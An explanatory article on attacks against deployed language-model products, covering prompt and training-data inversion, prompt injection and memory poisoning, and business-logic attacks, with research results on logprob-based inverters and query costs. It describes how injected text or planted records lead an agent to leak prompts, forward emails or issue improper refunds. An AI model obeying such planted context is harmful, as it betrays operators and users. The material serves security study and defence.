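# Model inversion, context manipulation and business-logic attacks on deployed large language models

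## What are these three attacks, and which parts of a deployed model do they target?

Companies build large language models, which are programs that continue text, into products that answer customers, search records and carry out transactions. Attackers can target several parts of these products. Model inversion recovers hidden information from the outputs of the model or its surrounding system. Context manipulation plants false material in what the model reads. A business-logic attack uses the model to get an outcome that the application's rules forbid, such as a ticket without payment.

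All three attacks target a deployed model, meaning a language model in use inside a product, together with the prompts, data, tools and code around it. These surroundings matter at least as much as the model, which has no operator's instructions to leak and no way to issue refunds until a company builds it into a product.

### The parts of a deployed model

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that may be a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. For a sequence of tokens x₁ to xₜ, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one:

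p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

Software builds a reply one token at a time by picking a token from this distribution, adding it to the sequence and running the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities at each step. Because long products of small numbers are awkward to work with, programmers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Each logarithm is called a log-probability, or logprob. A token with probability 0.5 has a logprob of about −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a logprob of about −4.61. Some services return logprobs with the text, and others return only the text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists whether an attacker can see logprobs as one of the ways attackers' access differs.

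The tokens to the right of the bar are the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. Suppose an airline runs an assistant that finds flights, takes payments and issues refunds, and a passenger asks for a refund because she can no longer travel. The airline's software first assembles the context from several sources. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and which users usually cannot see, and adds the conversation so far. It then searches the airline's policy pages and inserts the passages that seem relevant. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, and the search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The software may also add stored memory, such as a note from last year that this passenger holds a gold card.

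The model can reach the booking database only through a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Ordinary code runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. A language model that can act in this way is called an agent.

The tools connect the model to the back end, the code that stores bookings and moves money. The airline wants to enforce business rules, such as no ticket without payment, no cash refund on the cheapest fares, and no refund above the sum the passenger paid. It can write a rule into the system prompt or add a back-end check, which is ordinary code outside the model that tests whether an action is allowed before it goes ahead. A rule that is only in the system prompt fails whenever the model doesn't follow it.

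| Part | In the airline assistant | Who can write to it | Attack that targets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text from which the model learned, perhaps including old customer chats | The model's developer; the airline, if it trained the model further | Model inversion |
| System prompt | Fare rules, refund limits, tone | The airline | Model inversion |
| Conversation | The passenger's messages and the replies | The passenger | Context manipulation |
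| Retrieved documents and their embeddings | Policy pages, past emails | The airline, and anyone whose text the search covers | Context manipulation (the text); model inversion (the embeddings) |
| Stored memory | Notes on each passenger | The assistant, from earlier conversations | Context manipulation |
| Tool results | Booking and payment records, web pages | The back end and outside services | Context manipulation |
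| Tool calls and back-end code | Search, charge, refund | The model requests, the code executes | Business-logic attack |

### Definitions, and where the names come from

Model inversion means recovering hidden inputs or training data from a model's outputs or internal values. The term comes from research on privacy in machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to Fredrikson and co-workers, who reconstructed typical examples of a class from a trained classifier. They add that such attacks produce images similar to the training images, not the training images themselves. For language models, the term also covers prompt inversion, which recovers the hidden prompt, and training-data extraction, which gets a model to output text it memorised in training. Calculating a prompt from logprobs and inducing the model to repeat it both count as model inversion, since both recover a hidden input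 from outputs.

Context manipulation means changing any part of the context so that the model acts as the attacker wants. The term is newer and comes from work on agent security. Its best-known form is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in text whose author had no authority to give them. The injection is direct when the user types it and indirect when it is in data the model reads, such as an email or a web page. An attacker can also manipulate the context without giving instructions, by planting false records in an agent's stored memory. This is called memory injection or memory poisoning. For example, the attacker could add a false note that a passenger has already paid. Such a note may do more damage than an instruction because it looks like all the other notes.

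A business-logic attack uses an application's permitted functions to obtain an outcome its business rules forbid. The name comes from web-application security, where testers distinguish coding mistakes, such as a form that lets a stranger run database commands, from logic flaws, such as a shop accepting the same discount code twice. With a logic flaw, every request is valid and the code runs as written, but the customer gets something the owner never meant to give. An attacker might, for example, get the airline assistant to use its refund tool on a non-refundable fare.

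These definitions overlap because each is based on a different feature of an attack. Inversion is defined by what the attacker learns, context manipulation by what the attacker changes, and a business-logic attack by the result. A passenger who plants a false payment record in the assistant's memory and then collects a refund has carried out both context manipulation and a business-logic attack.

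### What each attack exploits

Model inversion exploits the operator's assumption that outputs do not reveal inputs. This assumption is unsafe because, as the formula above shows, the model computes every token from the whole context, including the hidden parts. For example, if the system prompt contains an instruction to offer vouchers before cash, the model might give "voucher" a probability of 0.9 after the words "we can refund you with a", compared with 0.2 without the instruction (the figures are invented). Anyone who sees the probabilities, or counts how often each answer appears over many conversations, learns something about the hidden instruction.

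Even an application that shows users only one of two verdicts can leak its hidden prompt. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, describes an attacker who can make the verdict depend on a letter of the prompt. Each query halves the possible letters, so the attacker needs at most five to identify one. This is a worked scenario, not an experiment, and nccdavid concedes that the model may answer wrongly, which would force the attacker to repeat the question in different forms. OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software security, advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover hidden instructions and to keep passwords and other secrets out of them, according to *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP.

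Context manipulation exploits the model's tendency to accept its context as true. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data, and they compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers do mark which text comes from whom and train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than a stranger's, but Vassilev and colleagues judge that current measures of this kind do not protect fully against every technique. A model may reject an absurd claim, but a plausible false one is harder to detect. For example, a note that a fare was paid in full has the same form whether the airline's code or an attacker wrote it, and the model has no payment records of its own to check it against.

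The application makes the third assumption when it accepts the model's conclusions. If the airline's model requests a $180 refund on a booking, the back end receives a well-formed call from a trusted component and may pay it without further checks. The assistant often has wider access than the passenger it serves. nccdavid describes a model that can read several customers' financial records where the ordinary user interface would block such a request, so an attacker who steers the model gains its access. He recommends treating the model itself as a potential attacker and denying it anything one would deny an attacker. This is so strict that an airline following it to the letter could hardly let an assistant issue refunds, but the reasoning is sound. Even a faultless model will conclude that a refund is due if its context contains a false record of payment, so a better model does not remove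 the need for a check outside the model.

### How one attack prepares another

A recovered system prompt can show an attacker which rule to target. Suppose prompt inversion on the airline assistant reveals instructions to waive the change fee for passengers who mention a bereavement and to send refunds above $200 to a member of staff. The attacker now knows to claim a bereavement and to keep refund requests to $200 or less. StackHawk's *Understanding and Protecting Against LLM07*, a security vendor's guide, says that the danger of a leaked prompt often comes from such contents rather than the leak itself, and that a patient attacker can often infer the rules from the assistant's behaviour without seeing the exact text.

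This first step may take little effort. Promptfoo's *Black Box System Prompt Leakage in Real World LLM Applications*, a vendor's summary of a research paper, reports that 1,064 of 1,200 deployed applications (89%) across six commercial platforms leaked prompt content in response to adversarial questions. Promptfoo did not verify the result independently. Not every leaked prompt contains a rule worth attacking, and many presumably contain little beyond a name and a tone of voice.

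An attacker can also prepare an attack without accessing the target application. *AI Model Inference API Access*, an entry in the US non-profit MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, notes that many products rely on the same few models, so an adversary can look for weaknesses through a model's public interface and then target the applications built on that model.

False context can also come before disclosure. Vassilev and colleagues cite research demonstrations in which an indirect injection makes a model forward a user's emails to the attacker, or send uploaded data to a web address the attacker controls. Context manipulation leads directly to a business-logic attack whenever the planted falsehood concerns a fact that a rule depends on, such as whether a payment was made.

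### Neighbouring attacks

Jailbreaking is the attack newcomers most often confuse with these three. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack that aims to get around restrictions on a model's outputs, typically its refusal to produce harmful material. A business-logic attack aims to make the application do something forbidden, though the attacker may use jailbreaking methods such as role-play. The distinction is less clear when the assistant only makes a promise. If a passenger coaxes the airline's assistant into writing that she will receive a full refund, and no tool runs, the airline has so far lost nothing. Whether this is a bad output or a broken business rule depends on whether the airline has to honour the promise.

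In membership inference, the attacker already has a particular record and tries to learn only whether it was in the training data, which is a narrower goal than model inversion. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide for people who defend AI systems, estimates that model inversion takes thousands of queries when the attacker knows nothing about the model and roughly a tenth of that with full knowledge, whereas membership inference on a known person may take a single query. These figures are meant for planning and are not measurements. Membership inference can also recover unknown data when the attacker has a list of candidates. Someone who knows all but the last two digits of a passenger's booking number can test each of the hundred possibilities and, if the tests are reliable, find the full number. Vassilev and colleagues describe training-data extraction that also combined candidates with membership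 tests. Researchers prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to produce text and then used membership inference to pick out the passages that came from its training set.

Model extraction differs from inversion in that the attacker copies the model rather than recovering data from it. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker sends many queries, saves the answers and trains a separate model to imitate them, perhaps to avoid paying for the original. A copy of the airline assistant would be harder to classify, because it would imitate the assistant's refund decisions and so reproduce the effect of the hidden prompt without containing its text. This is still model extraction, since the attacker has obtained a behaviour. It becomes prompt inversion once the attacker works back from the behaviour to the instructions.

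A rough test for an ordinary software flaw is whether the attack still works without the model. If any passenger can send a request straight to the airline's refund function and receive money, the flaw is a missing access control, which would exist without the assistant. If the function instead accepts requests only from the assistant but still does not check them against the payment ledger, the missing check is also a software flaw. But an attacker can exploit it only through the model's judgement, so the attack is also a business-logic attack on a deployed model. Many real cases probably involve flaws in both the model and the code.

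### The official classifications

The three attacks do not form one official category. OWASP, MITRE and NIST each cover most of the ground and divide it differently.

OWASP's current list of ten risks for language-model applications, dated 3 August (OWASP, 2026), ranks prompt injection first. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a vendor's account of the changes, that entry now extends to injections that persist in memory, so it covers a good part of context manipulation. Model inversion is spread across three entries. Recovered personal data fits sensitive information disclosure, which is second on the list. Recovered system prompts fit hidden context exposure, the eighth entry, which also covers developer instructions, tool descriptions and policy information. Text rebuilt from embeddings fits the ninth, vector and embedding weaknesses, as do poisoned search results, which are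 a form of context manipulation. The nearest entry for business-logic attacks is excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third and concerns systems with more functionality, permissions or autonomy than they need. The fit is loose, because an airline assistant with only the permissions it needs to issue refunds can still pay the wrong person.

MITRE uses the word "inversion" more narrowly. In its *Invert AI Model* technique, the attacker reconstructs training data from the confidence scores that a model's interface returns, and does not target hidden prompts. The parent entry, *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, groups this technique with membership inference and model extraction because all three extract private information through that API. Prompt injection has a separate entry in ATLAS.

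NIST sorts attacks mainly by the attacker's objective. Its index for generative AI has five headings (availability, integrity, privacy, misuse and supply chain), and prompt injection appears under four of them. Prompt extraction and data extraction are listed under privacy. Vassilev and colleagues discuss model inversion by name only in their chapter on predictive systems such as classifiers, as a kind of data reconstruction. Business-logic attacks are missing from the index because Vassilev and colleagues limit their scope to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, although they do mention attackers who manipulate an agent's use of its tools. A refund rule missing from the back end is not a statistical weakness, so a team that tested the airline assistant against the NIST index alone could overlook it even if they found every leaked prompt and injected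 instruction.

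## Can a hidden prompt be recovered from a model's outputs?

In laboratory tests, researchers have recovered short hidden prompts word for word, at best about 60% of the time. Most of those prompts were a sentence or two long, the target models were small and open, and the attacker often saw more of the output than a chat window shows. Long system prompts have proved much harder to recover.

An attacker can ask the model to repeat its hidden prompt, or can infer the prompt from the model's answers to harmless questions. Inferring it requires a specially trained program, but a filter for suspicious requests won't catch the questions because they look ordinary.

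### Why next-token probabilities reveal earlier text

A model computes next-token probabilities from its whole context, so a change anywhere in the hidden prompt can shift them. The shift is rarely as obvious as in the voucher example, and more often consists of tiny changes to the probabilities of thousands of unlikely tokens.

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, tested how long such traces last. They took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word near the start of each with a synonym, and compared the next-token probabilities with and without the swap at points progressively further along the passage. They used Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters.

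They measured the change in two ways. The first was Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which weights each token by its probability, so the likeliest tokens dominate it. It can fall to zero as the swapped word gets farther back in the text. For the second, they stored every probability as a 16-bit number and counted the bits that differed, which gives a rare token as much weight as a common one. This count did not fall to zero. A word from many sentences back may no longer affect what the model is likely to write next, but it still changes the probabilities of words the model would almost never write.

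### How to train an inverter

Researchers train a second model, called an inverter, to turn these traces back into words, because no formula can do it. Morris and colleagues gathered 2.33 million instructions from public datasets into a collection called Instructions-2M. They ran the target model on each instruction and recorded v, the list of probabilities for the next token. They then trained the inverter on these pairs to assign a high probability to the prompt that produced each v. To recover an unknown prompt, an attacker reads v from the target model and feeds it to the inverter, which outputs its best guess.

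Morris and colleagues used T5-base, a text-to-text model with 222 million parameters, as their inverter. T5 takes a sequence of word vectors of 768 numbers each, whereas v holds 32,000, one for every token in Llama 2's vocabulary. The researchers therefore took the logarithms, padded the list with zeros, split it into 42 pieces of 768 and passed each piece through a small network, whose output took the place of a word vector. The attacker needs the target's probabilities for every training prompt, but not access to its weights.

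Three scores recur in this research. Exact match is the share of prompts that the inverter reproduces perfectly. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of recovered tokens that occur in the true prompt) and recall (the share of true tokens that the inverter recovered), and it ignores word order. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts matching runs of one to four words and penalises output that is too short. All three run from 0 to 100.

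The scores can mislead anyone who cares about a particular rule. Suppose the airline's hidden instruction is "Never refund more than 200 dollars" and the inverter returns "Never refund more than 500 dollars". Counting words as tokens, five of six match, so token F1 is 83 and BLEU is 54, yet the attacker has the wrong limit. The guess "Do not pay back over 200 dollars" has a token F1 of only 31, although it states the rule correctly.

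On held-out prompts from Instructions-2M, the inverter recovered 27% exactly from Llama 2 7B, with a BLEU of 59 and a token F1 of 78. It recovered 23% exactly from Llama 2 Chat, the version further trained for conversation. The prompts were short. The inverter handled at most 64 tokens, and the average prompt length in the source datasets ranged from 7 to 32 words.

Recovery was less accurate on prompts unlike those in training. Morris and colleagues tested requests for code and questions people had asked an assistant, taken from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) dataset. With Llama 2 Chat as the target, they recovered 8% of the code requests and 7% of the HH questions exactly.

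The inverter also recovered the general form of a prompt better than its details. It reconstructed one question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as a question about *The Catcher in the Rye* with the same structure. In a separate test on prompts with personal details, the inverter for the base model recovered the country in 76% to 87% of cases and the surname in about 1%. An inverter like this would probably reveal that the airline has a refund limit more often than it would reveal the figure.

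The inverter needs nearly the whole list of probabilities. In a smaller trial, Morris and colleagues gave it only the 1,000 likeliest tokens, which hold 98% of the probability on average, and BLEU fell from 38.5 to 21.4. With only the top ten, it was 4.6. This method can therefore recover very little of a prompt from a service that returns only the five or ten highest logprobs.

### Reading several steps at once

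The 2023 inverter used only the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Much of a prompt may not affect that token. For example, if the airline assistant opens every answer with "Thank you", its instructions on change fees will show more clearly in later tokens, where the answer discusses fees.

Reading more steps used to be impractical because each step adds a list as long as the vocabulary. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduces PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), a method that shortens each list without losing information.

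It relies on the last stage of the model's computation. At each step the model produces a hidden state h, a list of D numbers, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix W with one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. The results are the logits:

ℓ = Wh

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The number of probabilities, V, is much larger than D, the length of h. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, V is 100,277 and D is about 4,600, according to an earlier estimate. The probabilities are computed from h, so they contain no more information than h does.

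The sum in the denominator stands in the way of getting h back, since it mixes all the logits together. It is the same for every token, though, so it cancels when one subtracts one logprob from another. With the last token as the reference:

log pᵢ − log p_V = ℓᵢ − ℓ_V = (wᵢ − w_V) · h

Here wᵢ is row i of W. This is the additive log-ratio transform. Each difference is a weighted sum of the entries of h, and D of them together form the vector Ah, where A is a D × D matrix. If A has full rank, Ah contains the same information as h in different coordinates. The attacker doesn't need to know A, because the inverter trains on data in those same coordinates.

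A toy model with a vocabulary of four words and a hidden size of two shows the procedure. Let h = (1, 2) when the airline assistant is about to choose its next word.

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Logprob minus that of "sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voucher | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.089 | −2.42 | 2 |
| cash | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.242 | −1.42 | 3 |
| refund | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.657 | −0.42 | 4 |
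| sorry | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.012 | −4.42 | 0 |

The difference for "voucher" equals 2h₁ and the one for "cash" equals h₁ + h₂. Someone who knows W can solve 2h₁ = 2 and h₁ + h₂ = 3 to get h = (1, 2). Without W, they can use the pair (2, 3) itself, which is just as informative. The difference for "refund" adds no information, because it always equals half the "voucher" difference plus the "cash" difference. Three logprobs are therefore enough here, and D + 1 are enough in general. If a different system prompt moved the hidden state to (2, 1), the pair would become (4, 3), giving the inverter a different input to learn from.

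In practice, Nazir and colleagues used D + 100 randomly chosen tokens, because some rows of W are nearly dependent on one another and an unlucky choice loses information. They passed one compressed list per step through a small adapter into T5-base and trained it on the same instructions as before. With a single step, exact match on Llama 2 Chat was 24%, about the same as the best version of the 2023 inverter, which is good evidence that the compression discards nothing useful. Exact match rose to 41% with sixteen steps.

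The same inverter, trained on 16 steps, improved again when it read 32 in the test. The gain was largest on code requests to Llama 2 Chat, where exact match rose from 23% to 57%. Nazir and colleagues suggest that T5's original training on longer text explains the improvement.

The table gives exact-match rates by target model and test set. For comparison, it includes the best result Morris and colleagues got by asking the model for its prompt.

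| Target and method | Instructions-2M | Code requests | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B: one-step inverter | 27% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama 2 7B: PILS, trained on 16 steps, tested on 32 | 51% | 48% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B: best direct request | 37% | 62% | 65% |
| Llama 2 Chat: one-step inverter | 23% | 8% | 7% |
| Llama 2 Chat: PILS, 16 and 32 | 45% | 57% | 10% |
| Llama 2 Chat: PILS, trained on 32, tested on 64 | 51% | 60% | 13% |
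| Llama 2 Chat: best direct request | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: PILS, 16 and 32 | 33% | 22% | 5% |

The headline figure of 60% is for code requests, which tend to be short and formulaic. PILS perfectly recovered "Write a Python script to find the average of numbers stored in an array", for example. With the same inverter, token F1 was 93 on that set and 66 on the HH set. Nazir and colleagues attribute the weaker results on chat models to post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to converse and to refuse. Chat models avoid repeating their input word for word, which base models do freely. Refusals may add to the difficulty on HH, since many different harmful questions get nearly the same apology.

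Llama 3.1 seems harder to invert than Llama 2, and Nazir and colleagues suspect that its more thorough post-training is the reason. However, the comparison is not quite even, because the Llama 3.1 inverter trained for 50 passes over the data instead of 100, and the results include no 64-step test for it. The fair comparison is with the row for 16 and 32 steps, which narrows the gap on Instructions-2M to 33% against 45%, though the gap on code remains wide.

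More steps help largely because replies echo prompts. Nazir and colleagues tracked individual words of a prompt as the inverter processed more of the reply. The word "afraid" became recoverable when the model wrote "fear", a clue that a human reader could also have used. But "felt" became recoverable when the model wrote "have", so the probabilities revealed information that was missing from the visible text.

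### Why simply asking sometimes works better

When the target was the base model, the best direct request beat PILS on both unfamiliar test sets, scoring 65% to PILS's 35% on HH. A base model is trained only to continue text, so when a prompt is followed by a line announcing a copy of it, the most likely continuation is that copy. Because the prompt is in its context, the model can copy a rare surname as easily as a common verb, whereas an inverter has to infer the surname from weak evidence in the model's outputs. PILS did better than direct requests on Instructions-2M, where the test prompts resemble its training prompts.

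The figures for direct requests overstate what a real attacker could expect, because Morris and colleagues tried 20 wordings and picked the best one after seeing the scores. The average wording recovered 13% of the code prompts and 14% of the HH prompts exactly. An attacker cannot check the answers against the true prompt and would have to guess which wording had worked, though getting the same text from several wordings would be a good sign.

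Exact-match scoring can also miss a successful extraction. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) ran 27 requests of this kind on the same base model and got no exact matches, but the best wording had a token F1 of 86 on Instructions-2M. The model may have added a few words before or after the copied prompt, which would prevent an exact match but hardly hinder an attacker.

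Morris and colleagues placed each hidden prompt in Llama 2 Chat's system instructions, with an order not to disclose it. None of the 20 wordings they used to ask for it recovered any prompt exactly. An inverter still works in this setting because it doesn't need the model to cooperate. The hidden prompt affects the model's output probabilities even when the model refuses.

Chat products do not always keep their prompts secret when asked. Most of the deployed applications in the research that Promptfoo summarised leaked some prompt content. Leaking some content is a much looser standard than yielding a perfect copy, and the applications ran on other models. Still, someone attacking a real product would presumably try asking first.

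### What the probabilities cost to collect

Few services return the full list of probabilities, but an attacker can sometimes extract it through repeated queries. The API must return the logprob of the most likely token, have a setting that always selects that token, and accept a logit bias, a number the user adds to the logit of a chosen token. Suppose "refund" is the most likely next word, with a logprob of −0.42, and the attacker wants the logprob of "cash". The attacker raises the bias on "cash" until the model selects it instead. If that takes a bias of 1.00, the logprob of "cash" is −0.42 − 1.00 = −1.42, as in the toy table.

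Binary search finds the bias efficiently, because each query halves the range in which it can lie. Starting from a range of 20 and stopping at a precision of 0.01 takes 11 queries, since 20 / 2¹¹ is just under 0.01. For a model the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, PILS needs about 4,600 values, so the cost is:

4,600 × 11 ≈ 50,000 queries per generation step

At one query a second, that is about 14 hours for a single step and more than nine days for sixteen, though an attacker could shorten this by running many queries in parallel. The 2023 method would need more than a million queries for its one step because it uses the whole vocabulary. Morris and colleagues also describe a variant for APIs that return the logprobs of the two most likely tokens. One query with a large known bias reveals a token's value directly, so this variant needs only about 4,600 queries per step.

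These figures cover the attack but not the training. PILS trained on about two million prompts with sixteen steps each. Collecting that data through binary search on a closed model would take roughly 1.6 trillion queries, and even a training set a hundred times smaller would take 16 billion. Collecting the training data therefore looks like a bigger obstacle than attacking one prompt.

An attacker could try to train an inverter on an open model and use it on a closed one. Nazir and colleagues devised a way to translate logprobs between models with different vocabularies, but their inverter transferred poorly. Trained on Llama 2 7B Chat, it had a token F1 of 84 on Instructions-2M for that model and 38 for Mistral 7B Instruct. They think it had come to rely on features specific to the model it was trained on.

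The attack also requires access to logprobs and the ability to set logit bias. In 2025 Nazir and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's API offered both. They added that some providers had deprecated logit bias while others kept it, and that removing it blocks this attack but sacrifices some functionality. Because providers change such settings, whether the attack is possible has to be checked for each service. A passenger who talks to the airline assistant through a web page sees only the text and cannot set logit bias.

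### Methods that need only text

A single reply contains much less information than the probabilities it was sampled from. Morris and colleagues trained an inverter on one sampled reply per prompt from Llama 2 Chat. It recovered no prompt exactly and had a BLEU score of 26, compared with 58 from probabilities.

An attacker can recover much of the missing information by collecting many replies to the same prompt, because each reply is a separate sample from the model's distribution and the differences between them reveal part of its shape. Zhang and colleagues used this idea in their method, output2prompt. They ran each hidden prompt 64 times at a high temperature, which makes replies more varied, and cut the replies to a few dozen tokens. Their T5 inverter took all 64 replies together as input and generated a candidate prompt.

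A standard encoder would compare every token with every other, so memory would grow with n²l² for n replies of l tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared tokens only within the same reply, because they reasoned that comparisons across independent replies would add little useful information. This reduces the growth to nl², a factor of 64 here. Training needed 30,000 prompts rather than two million, and took four hours on one graphics processor.

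On Instructions-2M, output2prompt recovered 41% of prompts exactly from Llama 2 7B and 21% from Llama 2 Chat. These rates roughly match or beat those of the one-step inverter, and output2prompt needs no access to probabilities. Increasing the number of replies from 64 to 256 brought almost no gain. But on the HH set, Nazir and colleagues measured only 1% exact recovery for output2prompt on Llama 2 Chat.

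Another approach uses the target model itself. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* that a model trained to produce replies from prompts already contains much of what is needed to recover prompts from replies. Feeding replies directly into the model worked badly, so they trained an encoder to turn a reply into a cleaned-up internal representation, from which the unchanged target model could write the prompt. They first trained the encoder to give similar representations to different replies from the same prompt, then to produce representations that led the model to write the correct prompt.

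Inv²A, a method from Ye and colleagues, requires the attacker to have the target model's weights. Ye and colleagues point out that some companies publish the weights of models they also run as a web service, including Qwen and DeepSeek. The requirement is therefore reasonable for a product built on such a model, but not for a closed one. With one reply per prompt from Llama 2 7B Chat, Inv²A recovered 10.4% of prompts exactly, averaged over eight instruction datasets. Under the same conditions, output2prompt recovered 4.0%, which shows how much it depends on having many replies. When Ye and colleagues used their encoder on other models without retraining it, the exact-match rate ranged from 0.9% on Qwen2-7B to 6.8% on Llama 2 13B.

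The newest of these methods needs only one reply and no access to the target model's weights. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a model to predict the previous token instead of the next one. They had Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, generate a passage of up to 256 tokens starting with each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. They then reversed the passages and trained a new model of the same size on them from scratch. After further training on 400 real prompts and their replies, this model could read a reply backwards and predict the prompt that came before it. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people publish their ChatGPT conversations, and were about 25 to 30 tokens long.

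On 100 test prompts to the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, BLEU was 63. It fell to 17 against Llama 2 7B Chat, with the inverter still built on Qwen. Suhail and colleagues report an "exact match" of 64.77 for Qwen, which cannot be the ordinary percentage of prompts copied perfectly. With 100 prompts, that percentage would be a whole number. It also could not exceed the average token F1, which they report as 64, because every perfect copy has a token F1 of 100. Their token F1 looks unusual too, because output2prompt scores only 21 on it in the same test while matching about 70% of the text on a measure of shared word sequences.

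| Method | What the attacker needs | Target model and prompts | Exact match | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| output2prompt (Zhang and colleagues) | 64 replies | Llama 2 7B, instructions | 41.0% | 67.7 | 83.8 |
| output2prompt | 64 replies | Llama 2 7B Chat, instructions | 21.1% | 56.8 | 79.5 |
| Inv²A (Ye and colleagues) | One reply, model weights | Llama 2 7B Chat, eight instruction sets | 10.4% | 41.8 | 65.9 |
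| PTP (Suhail and colleagues) | One reply | Qwen3-0.6B chat version, ShareGPT | Not comparable | 63.1 | Not comparable |
| PTP | One reply | Llama 2 7B Chat | Not comparable | 17 | Not comparable |

The rows differ in test prompts, number of replies and targets, so they do not form a ranking. Qwen3-0.6B has less than a tenth of the parameters of Llama 2 7B, and a high score on it is weak evidence about larger models. Suhail and colleagues also found the chat version easier to invert than the base version, the reverse of what Morris and Nazir found on Llama 2. Perhaps a small chat model restates the question so often that its replies reveal the wording.

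All of these methods are limited by the fact that different prompts can lead to the same reply, which no amount of training can change. Ye and colleagues give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both yield "2". A reply that short doesn't contain enough information to identify the prompt. Suhail and colleagues accept any prompt that leads the model to a similar reply. That may be good enough for someone who wants to imitate an application, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what its operator wrote.

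### Long system prompts and commercial models

The prompts in most of these tests were things a user might type. An operator's system prompt is usually longer, contains many separate instructions and accompanies whatever question the attacker asks. Nazir and colleagues tested PILS on a collection of role-play system prompts and another from custom assistants in OpenAI's GPT Store. Against Llama 2 Chat, BLEU was 8 on the role-play prompts and 11 on the Store prompts, compared with 79 on Instructions-2M. Further training on 50 examples raised the Store score to 16, though the test set had only 29 prompts.

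They think the likely reason is post-training, which discourages models from revealing such instructions. Prompt length probably matters too. Ye and colleagues saw BLEU decline as prompts grew longer, and the inverter behind PILS was trained on short instructions. The attack also used only one question, which asked the assistant who it was. The answer would reveal something about the assistant's role and tone but might omit most of its rules.

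Zhang and colleagues' system-prompt attack makes four ordinary requests, each for sixteen short items. The requests ask for descriptions of the assistant, questions a user might ask it, situations in which it would help, and comparisons with ChatGPT. A filter would have no reason to block them. The airline assistant would probably mention refunds and rebookings in its answers, and perhaps bereavement fares. It is much less likely to mention that refunds above $200 go to a member of staff, and the attack cannot recover an instruction that affects none of the answers.

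The best system-prompt scores come from Ye and colleagues, who used eight replies per prompt and Llama 2 7B Chat's weights. They recovered 2 of 500 prompts exactly, with a BLEU of 24, but GPT-4o, standing in for human judges, rated the recovered prompts 94 out of 100. The attack captured what each assistant was for but rarely the exact wording. That might be enough for a competitor copying the assistant, but not for a customer looking for an exact refund limit. GPT-3.5 wrote all the test prompts from the names and descriptions of real assistants, so they are probably more uniform than prompts written by real operators.

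None of the five papers reports a successful inversion of a long system prompt on a current commercial model. The commercial models they cover are GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all several generations old. Nazir and colleagues report that on GPT-3.5, output2prompt had a BLEU of 2 on the role prompts and 6 on the Store prompts before further training. Suhail and colleagues tested an inverter trained on Qwen on 100 short user prompts given to GPT-4o. They report that it often recovered a prompt's meaning but far less of its exact wording.

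The inverters would also need rebuilding for this task. Zhang and colleagues' inverter for system prompts handles at most 256 tokens, perhaps 200 words of English, so it could not write out a longer prompt even if the replies contained every word of it. Training a larger one requires many real system prompts, and Zhang and colleagues knew of no large, representative public collection. Nazir and colleagues expect such a collection would improve results considerably.

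## Can training data be recovered from a deployed model?

Researchers have recovered training data from several commercial language models, including nearly complete copies of a few famous novels. Such novels circulate widely online, so these results are weaker evidence about text that appeared only once in the training data, such as one passenger's old chat with the airline assistant.

The earliest work on model inversion used much simpler models, which predicted a number or a label and had no text to repeat. It raised the question of what counts as a leak, which also applies to language models.

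### Guessing a gene from a drug dose

In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) tested whether someone with a formula for predicting doses of the anti-clotting drug warfarin could work backwards from a patient's dose to the patient's genes. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on a gene called VKORC1, so medical researchers publish formulas that predict it from age, height, weight, other medicines and genetic markers. The patient records behind a formula often stay private.

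Their attacker knows the patient's stable dose y, some background x such as age and height, and how common each genotype is. For VKORC1 there are three possibilities: G/G, A/G and A/A. The attacker runs the formula f once for each genotype g and computes a score:

score(g) = p(g) × err(y − f(g, x))

p(g) is the share of patients with genotype g, and err measures how likely the formula is to be off by that amount. The attacker picks the genotype with the highest score. If part of the background is unknown, the attacker adds up the scores over all its possible values.

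Suppose a patient takes 26 mg a week, and the formula's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 mg. The figures in the table are invented, and a perfect prediction has an error term of 1.

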